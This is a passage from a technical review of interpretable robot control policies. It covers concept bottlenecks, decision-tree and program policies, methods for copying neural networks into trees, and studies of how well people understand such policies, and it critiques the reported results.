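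Wen and colleagues compared ConceptTree with four alternatives. In one, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text) picked the skills directly. Two others, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, were earlier concept bottlenecks with linear decision rules. The last used ConceptTree's own concept predictor with a linear rule instead of the tree. The table gives each policy's average completion rate, which is the percentage of the skill sequence it gets right before its first mistake. If a job takes ten skills and the fourth choice is wrong, the rate is 30 per cent. All the policies in the table could also use information from the previous step.

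| Policy | Fruit and snacks | Heating bread | Cola | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 43 | 68 | 20 | 5 |
| Label-free CBM | 34 | 12 | 36 | 13 |
| VLG-CBM | 56 | 29 | 25 | 17 |
| Same concepts, linear rule | 100 | 80 | 87 | 18 |
| ConceptTree | 95 | 85 | 95 | 37 |

The last two rows share a concept predictor, so the differences between them come from the decision rule. The tree did better on three tasks, most clearly on coffee, although its coffee results had a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs. Without the previous step's concepts, the tree's success rate for heating bread fell from 85 to 36 per cent, probably because an open microwave with bread in it looks much the same before and after heating.

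A typical decision in the bread task takes about four tests, few enough for a person to check. In one case the bread was already in the microwave, but the tree chose "open microwave". The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just under the tree's threshold of 0.578. When the researchers changed only that value to 1, the tree correctly chose "close microwave".

This is an advantage over an opaque policy, since a person could trace the error to one named value and see what it should have been. But the tree doesn't show why the value was 0.555. That depends on ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights and is as opaque as any other image network.

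### When a concept value means more than its name

The threshold in the bread example is a little odd, because bread is either in the microwave or not, and 0.555 is closer to yes than to no. The algorithm picked 0.578 because it separated the skills well in training, which is different from separating yes from no. In another of Wen and colleagues' examples, the threshold for "cabinet door open" was 0.29. A person who reads that test as "is the cabinet open?" will usually be right, but the tree is only comparing a value with 0.29.

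Values on a continuous scale can also carry information that isn't reflected in their names, a problem called leakage. Suppose the predictor outputs 0.91 for "bread visible" when the plate is empty and 0.97 when it is full. Both values mean that bread is visible, but a tree that tests whether the value is above 0.94 is distinguishing a full plate from an empty one, which a reader wouldn't guess from the name "bread visible".

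The skill loss could encourage leakage, because it rewards any concept values that help to identify the right skill, even if they carry information that does not fit the concept's name. In the coffee task, raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the completion rate from 44 to 80 per cent with a deeper tree. Wen and colleagues did not test whether this gain came from leakage or from better detection of things that are hard to see, such as liquid in a cup. In the cola task, the rate was 95 per cent with λ at 0.05 but 74 per cent at 0.5, and they suggest that a strong skill loss "can over-distort the concept space".

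A simple check would be to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the tree and measure how much performance drops. Rounding the value for "bread inside microwave" would have corrected that error, but rounding would not have helped with the cabinet, whose door was open although the value for that concept was only 0.20.

A concept may also detect something other than what its name suggests. ConceptTree's labels came from GPT-5.1, a vision-language model. To save money, the researchers had it label only the first of every 50 images and copied its answers to the other 49. They acknowledge that such labels may be unreliable for subtle visual states and complex spatial relations. Label quality also affected the tree, as performance fell on every task and the trees became much larger when they trained on similarity scores from CLIP, an older image-and-text model.

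Even if every label is correct, a predictor can match the labels without detecting the concept they name. The robot follows a fixed sequence of skills during data collection, so the bread might always enter the microwave just as the plate becomes empty. A predictor that had learned to detect an empty plate would then match every label for "bread inside microwave". Sagar and colleagues' robot had the same problem in its choice of action, since it seemed to avoid an orange box but was avoiding dark objects. In a concept bottleneck, the mistake can occur one step earlier, when the model predicts the concepts, and a concept's name can wrongly reassure people that the predictor detects it.

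### Features chosen by a vision-language model

Someone also has to decide which concepts to use. For ConceptTree, a language model proposed them and people removed the unsuitable ones. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) automates this choice with a method called iTRACE. GPT-4o receives example images and a short task description, and lists the features that matter for the next action. In Skiing, these include the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's sideways speed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes code that computes the features from an image already divided into segments. This code is far too slow for reinforcement learning, so the researchers train a small neural network to imitate it, and then train a tree policy on the network's outputs.

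iTRACE was tested on Skiing, on a grid world where the agent has to reach a red ball, and on a simple highway-driving simulator. In all three, its tree outperformed a neural network that used the same features and came close to a network trained on raw images. The other baselines were an untrained tree, random actions, and trees that GPT-4o and Claude wrote directly.

These results suggest that the features contain enough information to act on, but it is less certain that they measure what their names say. In the grid world, the small network agreed with the code on at least 97 per cent of yes-or-no features, which shows only that it copied the code well. To choose the code, the researchers generated 50 programs per task, discarded those that failed or always gave the same output, and kept the largest group that agreed. That group had 36 programs for Skiing, but only two each for the grid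 world and the highway. The researchers attribute this mostly to differences in how the programs scaled relative distances. They may well be right, but agreement between two programs out of 50 is weak evidence that a feature measures what it should.

The grid world also has a clear example of one variable carrying another's information. When no ball is in view, the software sets the ball's coordinates to x = 0 and y = −5, so a test such as "is the ball's y above −2?" could really be testing whether a ball is in view. Readers will misread the tree unless they know this convention.

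The researchers write that they "do not evaluate interpretability directly". They use performance as a proxy for whether the features are meaningful, and cite an earlier human study of similar trees. The Pong policies are a good reason to reject this proxy, since they scored well while relying on the wrong paddle.

### Named variables that the policy can bypass

A policy can have named intermediate variables without being a bottleneck. Qin and Zhao (2026), in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, trained a mobile robot to reach targets among obstacles. One network compresses 90 range readings into unnamed numbers. A second network turns these into two values, which the researchers call the safety and efficiency modes. A third network chooses the robot's speed and turn.

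Qin and Zhao trained the policy in four simulated environments in turn, to see whether it would forget the earlier ones. By the end, it reached the target in 100, 94, 90 and 89 per cent of runs. A version of DDPG, a standard learning method, reached it in 75, 43, 42 and 80 per cent, and the better of two variants designed to limit forgetting in 72, 56, 71 and 79 per cent. The robot also reached targets in two real test areas. These results show that the policy remembered the earlier environments well, but they are not evidence about the names of the modes.

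In one example run that Qin and Zhao describe, the robot started with the safety mode at 0.46 and the efficiency mode at 0.54, and safety rose to 0.76 as it neared obstacles by the target. The names aren't arbitrary, because during training fixed rules convert the modes into reward weights, including the penalty for coming too close to an obstacle. However, the network that chooses the action receives the unnamed numbers as well as the modes, so in principle the robot could drive well even if the network didn't use the modes. A direct test would be to hold the range readings fixed, switch the safety value from low to high, and see whether the robot slows down. If its motion doesn't change as the name implies, the modes do little to make the policy readable.

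### Which part a person can read

In ConceptTree, the step from the concept vector to the choice of skill is interpretable. A person can read this step exactly as the policy executes it, change one value and see the effect. The network that computes the concepts and the controllers that move the arm are not interpretable. Glanois and colleagues judge inputs and decision-making separately for mixed cases like this one.

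The readable step is only useful to someone in the kitchen if the concept values are right. A manufacturer should report how often each concept agrees with human labels on new images, including scenes where only one of two conditions that usually occur together is present. For example, if the plate and the microwave are usually empty at the same time, the images should include scenes where only one of them is empty. Without such a report, a person can tell which values led to an action but not whether those values described the scene correctly.

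Some policies need no concept predictor. A decision tree that tests an arm's joint angles takes its inputs almost directly from sensors, so the whole process from sensor reading to command can be called interpretable. The same isn't true of the warehouse robot's speed tree, because other software has to find the people first.

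## Policies written as trees, equations and programs

A policy whose inputs make sense to people also needs a decision rule that uses them well and is short enough to read. Researchers either train such a rule directly by trial and error, or train a neural network first and then fit a readable rule to it.

Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate, although the surrogates listed add up to 35.

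| Form of the policy | Learned directly | Fitted as a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical policy | 20 | – |
| Rules | 12 | 2 |
| Decision tree | 10 | 17 |
| Graph | 5 | 9 |
| Equation | 4 | 2 |
| Program | 3 | 5 |

The survey appeared in 2026, but its selection stops at 2024, so it omits some of the methods below. The counts show where researchers have worked, not what has succeeded, and some of the works had other aims. For example, four of the ten directly learned trees are included only because they store estimates of future reward in a tree.

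MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, is simple enough to show three of the forms side by side:

- Tree: if the velocity is below zero, push left; otherwise push right.
- Equation: force = 20 × velocity, within the engine's limits.
- Program: until the car reaches the flag, push right until it stops rolling right, then push left until it stops rolling left.

The tree, the equation and the program all push the car in the direction it is moving, but they aren't equivalent. The equation requires a version of the task in which the force can take any value, and it shows that a car at rest on the valley floor would never get a push. The tree uses only the current velocity, while the program has to keep track of which half of the swing the car is in. Saulières defines programs by constructs such as loops, conditions and sequences of steps.

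These examples are made up, but learned policies can closely resemble them. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trained a tree for the version with continuous force. Its main rule is to accelerate left when the velocity is negative and right when it is positive, and the car's position mostly determines how hard it accelerates.

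### Why trees are hard to train from reward

Reinforcement learning usually improves a neural network by following a gradient. For each weight, the software computes how a slight change would affect the output, then moves the weight in the direction that makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

This fails for the warehouse robot's speed tree, which stops the robot if anyone is less than one metre away. If the nearest person is two metres away, moving the threshold from 1 to 1.01 metres doesn't change the speed, so the derivative is zero and doesn't show whether to raise or lower the threshold. The average reward over many runs may well change smoothly with the threshold, but the software computes derivatives one state at a time. Choosing which input to test is harder still, because there is nothing halfway between "distance to the nearest person" and "weight of the load".

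One solution is to evolve the policy instead of training it with gradients. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, evolve ordered lists of rules such as "if the velocity is above 0.01 and the position is below −0.3, push right". The policy takes the action of the first rule whose conditions all hold, or a default action if none does. The software starts with random lists and repeatedly changes thresholds, conditions or actions, adds or drops rules, and splices pairs of lists together. A penalty favours short lists, and the user can cap the number of rules. Shahnazari and colleagues report scores comparable to deep reinforcement learning on three simple tasks with two to six inputs. Evolution has to test every candidate list, so it would probably struggle with more inputs.

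The other common solution is to make the tree soft. Instead of sending each state left or right, a soft test gives a probability,

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b))),

where x is the list of inputs, w a weight for each of them, b the threshold and α the steepness. The output is an average over all the leaves. For a tree with three tests and four leaves it is

L₁y₁y₂ + L₂y₁(1 − y₂) + L₃(1 − y₁)y₃ + L₄(1 − y₁)(1 − y₃),

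where L₁ to L₄ are the values at the leaves. Every part of this changes smoothly, so the gradient is useful again.

However, a soft tree is not very easy to read. Suppose a soft version of the robot's first test has a steepness of 5, with speeds of 0 and 0.3 metres per second at the two leaves. If someone is 1.1 metres away, y is 0.62 and the robot drives at 0.19 metres per second, a speed that appears nowhere in the tree. In a larger soft tree, each test may also weigh every input, and every leaf contributes to every action.

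Researchers therefore used to convert soft trees to hard ones after training by keeping only the input with the largest weight in each test and making the steepness infinite. This conversion can reverse a decision. With weights of 2 and −1, a threshold of 1 and inputs of 2 and 4, the full sum is 2×2 − 1×4 − 1 = −1, so the soft test leans towards "no". Dropping the second input changes the sum to 2×2 − 1 = 3, so the hard test gives "yes".

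### Interpretable Continuous Control Trees

Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, do the conversion at every step of training instead of once at the end. They call the result an Interpretable Continuous Control Tree. To choose an action, it goes through these steps:

1. In each test, turn the sizes of the weights into shares, fₖ = e^|wₖ| / Σⱼ e^|wⱼ|, and keep only the input k with the largest share.
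2. Go left if α(wₖxₖ − b) > 0 and right otherwise, until a leaf is reached.
3. At the leaf, compute the action from a short linear formula, Σ(βⱼxⱼ + φⱼ), which uses only the few inputs that the leaf ranks highest. The researchers set the number of inputs beforehand.
4. During training, add some random variation to the action so that the algorithm can explore. On the robot, use the action itself.

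In the paper's example, the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 2 and 1, and the threshold is 1. The first input has the larger weight, so the test becomes 2x₁ − 1 > 0, or x₁ > 0.5. Since the first input is 2, the state goes left.

The choices in the first two steps are hard, so their true derivatives are still useless. The software therefore uses the straight-through trick, which acts on the hard choice but computes the gradient as if it had used the soft shares and probabilities. The result seems to work as a guide in practice, though it is not the true gradient of the hard tree. Inputs that are not chosen in step 1 keep their weights, so one of them can replace the chosen input in a test later in training.

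A tree for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with eight inputs, shows what comes out. If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above zero, the policy sets

- main engine = 2.1 × (tilt) + 0.2
- side engines = 9.8 × (tilt) − 0.5.

An engineer can see that, along this path, the side engines respond to the tilt nearly five times as strongly as the main engine does.

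Paleja and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. These were balancing a pendulum, landing the lander, steering along a curving lane, and smoothing traffic on three road layouts (a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring and a figure of eight). On the single-lane ring, the policy controls one car among 21 simulated human drivers and receives the position and speed of all 22 cars. The table gives average rewards over five training runs. The copied tree comes from a method described below. Like the second control tree, it has a constant at each leaf instead of a formula.

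| Policy | Pendulum | Lunar Lander | Lane keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tree, two inputs per leaf | 1,000 | 258 | 459 | 122 | 1,280 | 1,089 |
| Control tree, constant leaves | 984 | 192 | 374 | 121 | 1,272 | 1,004 |
| Tree copied from the large network | 777 | 185 | 395 | 122 | 1,249 | 1,114 |
| Medium network | 1,000 | 289 | 468 | 122 | 1,240 | 1,078 |
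| Large network | 1,000 | 299 | 478 | 122 | 1,012 | 1,104 |

The researchers say that their trees match or outperform the networks by up to 33 per cent in driving, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. Both figures fit the results on the multi-lane ring, but they slightly overstate the trees' advantage. The 33 per cent matches a comparison with the average of three networks, including a small one that scored only 646. The trees lead the best network, the medium one, by about 3 per cent. The parameter figure fits a comparison with the large network, which has 83,458 parameters and did worse than the medium one, which has 3,266. A control tree with two inputs per leaf has 205 parameters, about 16 times fewer than the medium network. A tree with 16 leaves still keeps up with the networks in traffic, which is a good result and more important than the margin.

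It is less clear that direct training explains the control trees' success. Of the two trees with constant leaves, the copied one did better than the directly trained one on lane keeping and the figure of eight, about equally well on the single-lane ring, slightly worse on Lunar Lander and the multi-lane ring, and much worse only on the pendulum. Much of the control trees' success on lane keeping and Lunar Lander seems to come from the formulas at their leaves, and the researchers didn't try copying a network into a tree with formulas.

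Longer formulas are also somewhat harder to read. On Lunar Lander, where 200 points count as a successful landing, trees with eight leaves averaged 190 points with one input per formula, 258 with two, 276 with three and 301 with all eight. The tree quoted above uses one input per formula. Trees of this kind are the easiest to read, but their average score falls just short of a successful landing.

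Paleja and colleagues also ran a control tree on physical robots. Fourteen small cars drove round a figure of eight in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely, and the tree controlled one of them. A display beside the track highlighted the tests and the leaf in use at each moment. The demonstration showed that a person can watch such a policy decide in real time, but it did not measure how well the tree drives. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) added simulated stretches of two American highways in a follow-up, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, along with a study in which 34 people rated the trees as more interpretable than neural networks. They also prove that a deep enough control tree can approximate any continuous control policy, though such a tree might be far too large to read.

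### SYMPOL

Marton and colleagues took a similar approach in SYMPOL, which trains an ordinary decision tree with one input per test and a fixed action at each leaf. (If the action is continuous, the leaf holds the average of the actions tried during training.) For an input s and a threshold τ, each test computes

round(1 / (1 + e^(−(s − τ)))),

which is 1 if s is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. The software again ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. At every moment of training, the policy that acts is therefore a hard tree that someone could print out and read.

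Apart from its simpler leaves, SYMPOL differs from control trees mainly in its learning algorithm. Control trees were trained with an algorithm that reuses old experience, while SYMPOL is designed for algorithms that learn only from recent experience with the current policy. This makes training less stable, because changing the test at the top of a tree can send most states down a different path and so change what the policy experiences next. To compensate, SYMPOL collects increasing amounts of experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount. A neural network also estimates future rewards during training, but the robot doesn't need it afterwards.

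Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with neural networks and with trees trained to imitate those networks. SYMPOL matched the network on balancing a pole, where both scored the maximum of 500, and nearly matched it on continuous MountainCar, with 94 points against 95. It did worse on swinging up a pendulum, scoring −323 against −191, and failed on Lunar Lander, scoring −57 against 241, though the better of the imitation trees scored only −150 there. The researchers suggest that trees are better suited to environments made of categories than to those governed by physics, and SYMPOL did do well in grid worlds, scoring 0.95 against the network's 0.76 in one with lava to avoid. These results are not encouraging for robotics, because most robots have to deal with physics.

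In one of the grid worlds, reading the tree also revealed a flaw that the success rate had hidden. The goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. SYMPOL solved the task every time, but its tree never used the goal's position to steer. The policy kept an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and didn't step into lava. The researchers predicted that it would fail if the layout changed, and it got stuck as soon as they moved the goal or the lava. After they retrained it on random layouts, the new tree checked where the goal was. A network trained on the fixed layout had the same fault, but nobody could have found it by reading the weights.

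### Copying a neural network

The second route begins with a neural network that already performs well, which researchers call the teacher. Kohler and colleagues write three well-known copying methods as one loop:

1. Let a policy run. In the first round this is the teacher, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. For every state s that the policy visits, record the action the teacher would take there and a weight w(s).
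3. Add these records to those from earlier rounds.
4. Fit a new tree to the whole collection, so that records with larger weights count for more.
5. Repeat for the chosen number of rounds.

With one round and equal weights, this is behaviour cloning. With several rounds, it is DAgger ("dataset aggregation") if the weights are equal, and Q-DAgger if they depend on how much each decision matters. The tree-copying method VIPER is based on Q-DAgger.

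As with any behaviour cloning, small errors can build up, because the tree trains only on states that the teacher visited. Suppose a tree copies the teacher correctly in 99 per cent of those states, and a run lasts 100 steps. If the robot recovers from each mistake, it makes about one mistake per run. If the first mistake instead leads to unfamiliar states and the robot never recovers, it spends about 37 steps off course on average. DAgger's later rounds add examples of how to recover.

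Paleja and colleagues tested both methods. On the pendulum task, where the teacher scored 1,000, a cloned tree scored 155 and a DAgger tree 777. On lane keeping, the cloned tree scored −359 and the DAgger tree 395. The cloned trees had 256 leaves on both tasks, while the DAgger trees had only 32 and 16, so having training examples from the right states mattered more than the size of the tree.

DAgger treats all mistakes alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced Q-DAgger and VIPER to correct this. Many teachers come with an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the teacher afterwards. V(s) is the total if it follows the teacher from the start. The weight

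w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

is therefore what the worst possible action would cost.

Imagine a warehouse robot that sometimes passes the edge of a loading dock. In an open aisle, the teacher's action is worth 100 and the worst action 99, so the weight is 1. At the edge, the right turn is worth 100 and driving straight on is worth 0, so the weight is 100. Of 1,000 recorded states, 990 are in the aisle and 10 are at the edge. Now compare two small trees:

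- The first makes no mistakes in the aisle but drives off the edge in all 10 edge states.
- The second turns correctly at the edge but makes 100 harmless mistakes in the aisle.

DAgger would choose the first tree, which makes 10 errors to the second tree's 100. VIPER would choose the second, because the weighted errors total 1,000 for the first tree and 100 for the second. VIPER applies the weights by drawing a new training set in which each state appears in proportion to its weight. Here the edge states make up about half of that set instead of 1 per cent.

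Bastani and colleagues prove that the difference can be arbitrarily large. In an artificial example, a policy that always goes left disagrees with the teacher in only a tiny share of the states it visits but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees far more often and earns almost the maximum. They calculate each state's weight cautiously, assuming that the tree will take the worst action there. A state with one disastrous option therefore gets a large weight and takes up room in the training set, even if no tree would choose that option.

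VIPER's trees are reportedly about ten times smaller than DAgger's. But Marton and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well when both were limited to small trees. VIPER's weighting may therefore help more to shrink large trees than to improve small ones.

Kohler and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with about 40,000 copies of existing networks. The copies included linear policies, trees of several sizes and small neural networks. As a copying method, DAgger beat behaviour cloning both on classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and on simulated robots. On the classic tasks, the copies nearly always matched the original networks. On the simulated robots and on Atari games, even the best copying method performed worse on average than the originals.

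They compared all three methods only on the classic tasks, partly because the teachers for the simulated robots weren't compatible with Q-DAgger, so they used DAgger there instead. Q-DAgger gives the most weight to critical moments, but it has to find the worst action. That is easy when there are three to choose from and harder for a robot arm, whose motor commands can take any value. On Atari, where the actions are a short list of joystick moves, they tested both DAgger and Q-DAgger and got the best results with Q-DAgger.

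### Programs

A tree can't loop, and it can't remember anything unless one of its inputs records the past. Programs can do both, but they are hard to find because changing one symbol may completely alter a program's behaviour or stop it from running. Kohler and colleagues note that finding a program that meets a specification is NP-hard in general.

Verma and colleagues made programmatic policies prominent in 2018. According to Shahnazari and colleagues, their method expresses the policy in a high-level programming language and uses a trained neural network to guide the search for a program that behaves like the network. Saulières notes that the method also restricts which programs the search may consider, because it would otherwise take too long. This restriction keeps the result readable, but the best program it allows may not be very good. Bastani and colleagues remarked in the same year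 that neural networks outperformed such programs even on balancing a pole.

In 2019, Verma and colleagues tried a compromise between copying and direct training. Their method repeatedly improves a neural policy by gradient and then finds the closest program, so the final policy is a program shaped by reward. Other methods search for programs directly. Saulières describes one that places similar programs close together in a continuous space, then searches that space for a program that solves the task. Another builds a program piece by piece, using a search technique known from game-playing software, then tunes the numbers in it.

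Burke and colleagues describe a robot arm's manipulation task as a sequence of simple movements with understandable meanings, then use software to compress the sequence into a short program. If the robot picks up and places six blocks, for instance, the program might be a loop that runs six times. The loop is easier to read than a list of thirty movements, but the movements may still depend on controllers that nobody can read.

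Calling a policy a program says little about how readable it is. Kohler and colleagues print their linear MountainCar policy as a few lines of Python, and they can do the same with a neural network.

### Pruning a tree after copying

Trees copied from networks often contain unnecessary branches. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned them. Even for balancing a pole, the tree grew much larger than necessary when allowed to. Some cuts don't change any decisions, such as removing a test whose branches both end in the same action.

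For the rest, they compared three strategies. One limits the tree's depth, and another removes tests whose training examples nearly all have the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, counts how often the running policy visits each part of the tree and removes the least used parts first. After each cut, the software runs the policy again and measures its reward. If the reward has fallen too far, the software undoes the cut, splits the batch of removed parts in half and tries removing each half separately.

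Ringer and Tokic call the acceptance rule a non-inferiority test. Let R be the original tree's average reward, Δ the loss they allow per step, and Φ the lowest reward they will ever accept. A new tree passes if its reward is at least

min(max(R_previous − Δ, Φ), R − Δ).

Suppose the original tree's reward is 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160. The first pruned tree must then have a reward of at least 190. If its reward is 191, the minimum for the next tree is 181. The reward can therefore fall with each step, but never below 160. If pruning raises the reward to 215, the minimum for the next tree is still 190.

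This rule only compares averages, whereas a statistical non-inferiority test also allows for chance. In the continuous version of Lunar Lander, the original tree averaged 237 points with a spread of 96. The trees with 121, 120, 32 and 31 leaves averaged 137, 155, 206 and 168 points, respectively. It seems unlikely that a tree with 32 leaves is so much better than one with 121, or that removing one more leaf lowers the average by 38 points. Some of these differences are probably luck, so a single pass or failure doesn't mean much.

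A more serious problem for robots is that emergency branches are rarely used. Ringer and Tokic measure the reward after each cut because some seldom visited parts are crucial, but this protects a branch only if the test runs include the situation it is for. If nobody steps in front of the warehouse robot during those runs, the software could remove the branch that makes it stop without changing the reward. Ringer and Tokic recommend keeping a record of accepted cuts, which an engineer could check for any that removed a stop.

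### Lost performance and unreadable trees

Converting a soft tree can ruin it. Paleja and colleagues measured soft trees with constant leaves before and after conversion:

| | Pendulum | Lunar Lander | Lane keeping | Single-lane ring | Multi-lane ring | Figure of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 1,000 | 226 | 465 | 121 | 1,248 | 1,033 |
| After conversion | 5 | −452 | −43,526 | 68 | 665 | 323 |

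The pendulum tree has only one test and two leaves, so it is easy to see what went wrong in the conversion. Before conversion, the tree uses all four inputs to blend two constants into any force between them. Afterwards, it can produce only two forces and selects between them using one input. The readable tree is a different and much worse policy, so it would also mislead someone trying to understand the soft tree.

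Copying a network into a tree loses less performance, but the loss grows as tasks get harder. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) explains that the copy performs poorly whenever a tree approximates the teacher poorly. In Ringer and Tokic's experiments, the unpruned trees did about as well as their teachers on most classic tasks. But the reward fell from 8,898 to 5,023 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and from 3,917 to 1,815 on the two-legged Walker2d. On one version of Lunar Lander, the tree outscored its teacher, 233 to 149, perhaps because the simpler policy generalised better.

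Marton and colleagues measure the loss from conversion with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the trained policy's reward and the readable tree's, divided by the spread of the results. Statisticians count values above 0.8 as large. The loss was about 2.5 to 3.4 for copied trees, 3.1 for converted soft trees and almost zero for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's low value is nearly guaranteed, because the policy it trains is already the readable tree. A low value doesn't show that the tree performs well, and SYMPOL's Lunar Lander policy failed even though it lost nothing in conversion.

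A larger tree can recover some of the lost performance. On the pendulum swing-up, Marton and colleagues' copied trees scored −1,251 with up to five tests per decision and −854 with up to eight. Across all the tasks, the smaller copied trees had about 60 nodes (tests and leaves together) and the larger ones about 292. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50. The converted soft trees were the smallest, with 16 or 17 nodes, but they performed very poorly.

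The usual way of fitting a tree to copy another policy makes the tree larger than necessary. Marton explains that the standard algorithm never revises earlier tests, whereas gradient training adjusts all the tests together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes a related criticism of VIPER, whose trees are much smaller than DAgger's but still not the best possible for their size.

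Even a very large tree may not be enough to control a walking robot well. The Walker2d tree could have up to 1,024 leaves with six motor commands each, or more than 6,000 numbers before counting the tests, which is more than anyone would read from beginning to end. It still earned less than half of its teacher's reward.

Bastani and colleagues intended their trees, which had up to 1,000 nodes, to be checked by a computer rather than read by people. In a simplified version of Pong with one paddle and a wall, they described the tree and the motion of the ball as a set of linear conditions. They then used a solver to check whether a ball starting in the upper half of the screen would always come back up within 40 steps. The solver found a starting position from which the paddle missed. They made the paddle slightly longer and repeated the check, which proved that the policy never loses. This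 method relied on exact equations for the ball's motion. They had no such equations for the Atari version of Pong, so there they could check only how the tree responds to small changes in its inputs.

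## Measuring the interpretability of a policy

Researchers who train trees and programs often use a count to support calling them interpretable. Ringer and Tokic count a tree's leaves, and Paleja and colleagues count parameters. Counting is easy, but it is evidence of interpretability only if people understand policies with fewer parts better. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation by how much they involve real people and real tasks.

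In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real work. Suppose some warehouse robots keep stopping for no apparent reason. Researchers could give one group of maintenance technicians the printed decision tree that controls their robot and another group heat maps of the network that controls theirs, then count how many in each group find the fault. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also comparing these results with how well technicians do when a colleague explains the robot to them.

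A human-grounded evaluation still tests people, but on a simpler task. Researchers could give volunteers who have never worked with robots the robot's decision tree and its distance to the nearest person, then ask how fast it will drive. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, the researchers would tell the volunteers that the robot had stopped and ask what would have to change for it to drive on.

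A functionally grounded evaluation uses a proxy metric, such as the number of tests in a decision tree, instead of experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the metric or the type of model. They also accept it when a method is still immature or when such experiments would be unethical. The ethical exception could matter for robots, because driving a self-driving car towards pedestrians to test whether they can predict its behaviour would endanger them.

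Good results at one level may not carry over to another. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the explanation people need depends partly on how much time they have and how well they know the task. For example, a technician may have an afternoon to study a decision tree, while a picker in the robot's path has about a second. None of the experiments described below tested a robot's intended users doing their actual work.

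### Working out a policy's output by hand

Paleja and colleagues ran a forward-simulation experiment with their control trees, in which each test uses one input and each leaf holds short formulas. Thirty-four people with an average age of 25 took an online survey. Each of them saw three policies for driving a car:

- a control tree, drawn as a diagram
- a control tree written out as a paragraph of rules, with one part for each leaf
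- a neural network

For each policy, participants received a list of input values and calculated what the car would do. They did this for three sets of inputs. Each policy had two outputs, acceleration and lane changing, so each participant gave six answers per policy. They also filled in a 13-item questionnaire on how interpretable each policy was. Some participants saw policies for a ring road with several lanes, and others for a simulated stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan. Some also saw a picture of the traffic.

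Participants gave more correct answers with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in 20). They were faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001 in each case). The results were similar on both roads. The tree and the paragraph didn't differ significantly on any measure, so the tree's advantage over the network doesn't seem to come from the diagram itself, although a study of 34 people could easily miss a small difference.

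A person can calculate a network's output by hand only if the network is tiny. The networks that Paleja and colleagues trained for the Michigan highway had 46, 862 and 71,426 parameters, so the participants presumably saw the smallest. If so, the number of parameters doesn't explain the result, because the trees for that highway had between 15 and 69. The trees differ from the network in how many parameters each decision uses. A tree with four leaves and two inputs per formula has 49 parameters, but a decision takes only two tests and two short formulas, while a network with 46 parameters uses nearly all of them for every decision.

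Participants didn't improve with practice and were most accurate and fastest on their first attempt with each policy, perhaps because they got tired or because the first questions involved fewer cars. Scores were slightly lower with the picture of the traffic, which makes sense if participants were mostly doing arithmetic, because the picture doesn't make the calculations easier. The experiment is good evidence that people can simulate single decisions of a small control tree, but it didn't test whether they could foresee how the car would behave over the next minute or notice a dangerous rule.

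The questionnaire measured people's opinions of the policies, which may not match how well they understood them. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study design that separates understanding from trust. In one task, participants use an Atari agent's readable policy to work out its next action by hand. In another, they watch clips of agents playing and rate how much they trust each agent's decisions from 1 to 5. Someone could give a high trust rating without being able to follow the policy at all.

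### Predicting a robot without reading its policy

Most people can predict what a lift will do without having seen its control program. A robot can also be easy to predict because of the way it moves. In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, from legible motion, which lets an observer work out the goal quickly. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. Most people would expect a straight path, but at first the arm could be heading for either cup. If the arm swings wide on the side of the cup it is going to pick up, an observer can tell sooner which cup it is reaching for. This is true whether an equation or a neural network computed the path.

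People can also learn from examples. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, participants watched simulated robots take the best route through small grid worlds. In one, a taxi collects and delivers a package. It receives a penalty for each step, an extra penalty for mud, and a reward for reaching a recharging station. The participants saw coloured shapes in place of the mud and the stations, so they couldn't rely on common sense.

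Each demonstration narrows down what the reward can be. Suppose a step costs 1. If the taxi takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, then crossing the mud must cost at least 2. If it crosses the mud elsewhere to save four steps, the cost is at most 4. In general, let w be the list of weights in the reward and μ the amounts of each feature, such as steps and mud, that a route collects. Every alternative to the route shown then gives a condition

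w · (μ_shown − μ_alternative) ≥ 0.

A person who has worked out roughly what everything costs can predict the taxi's route through a layout they have never seen.

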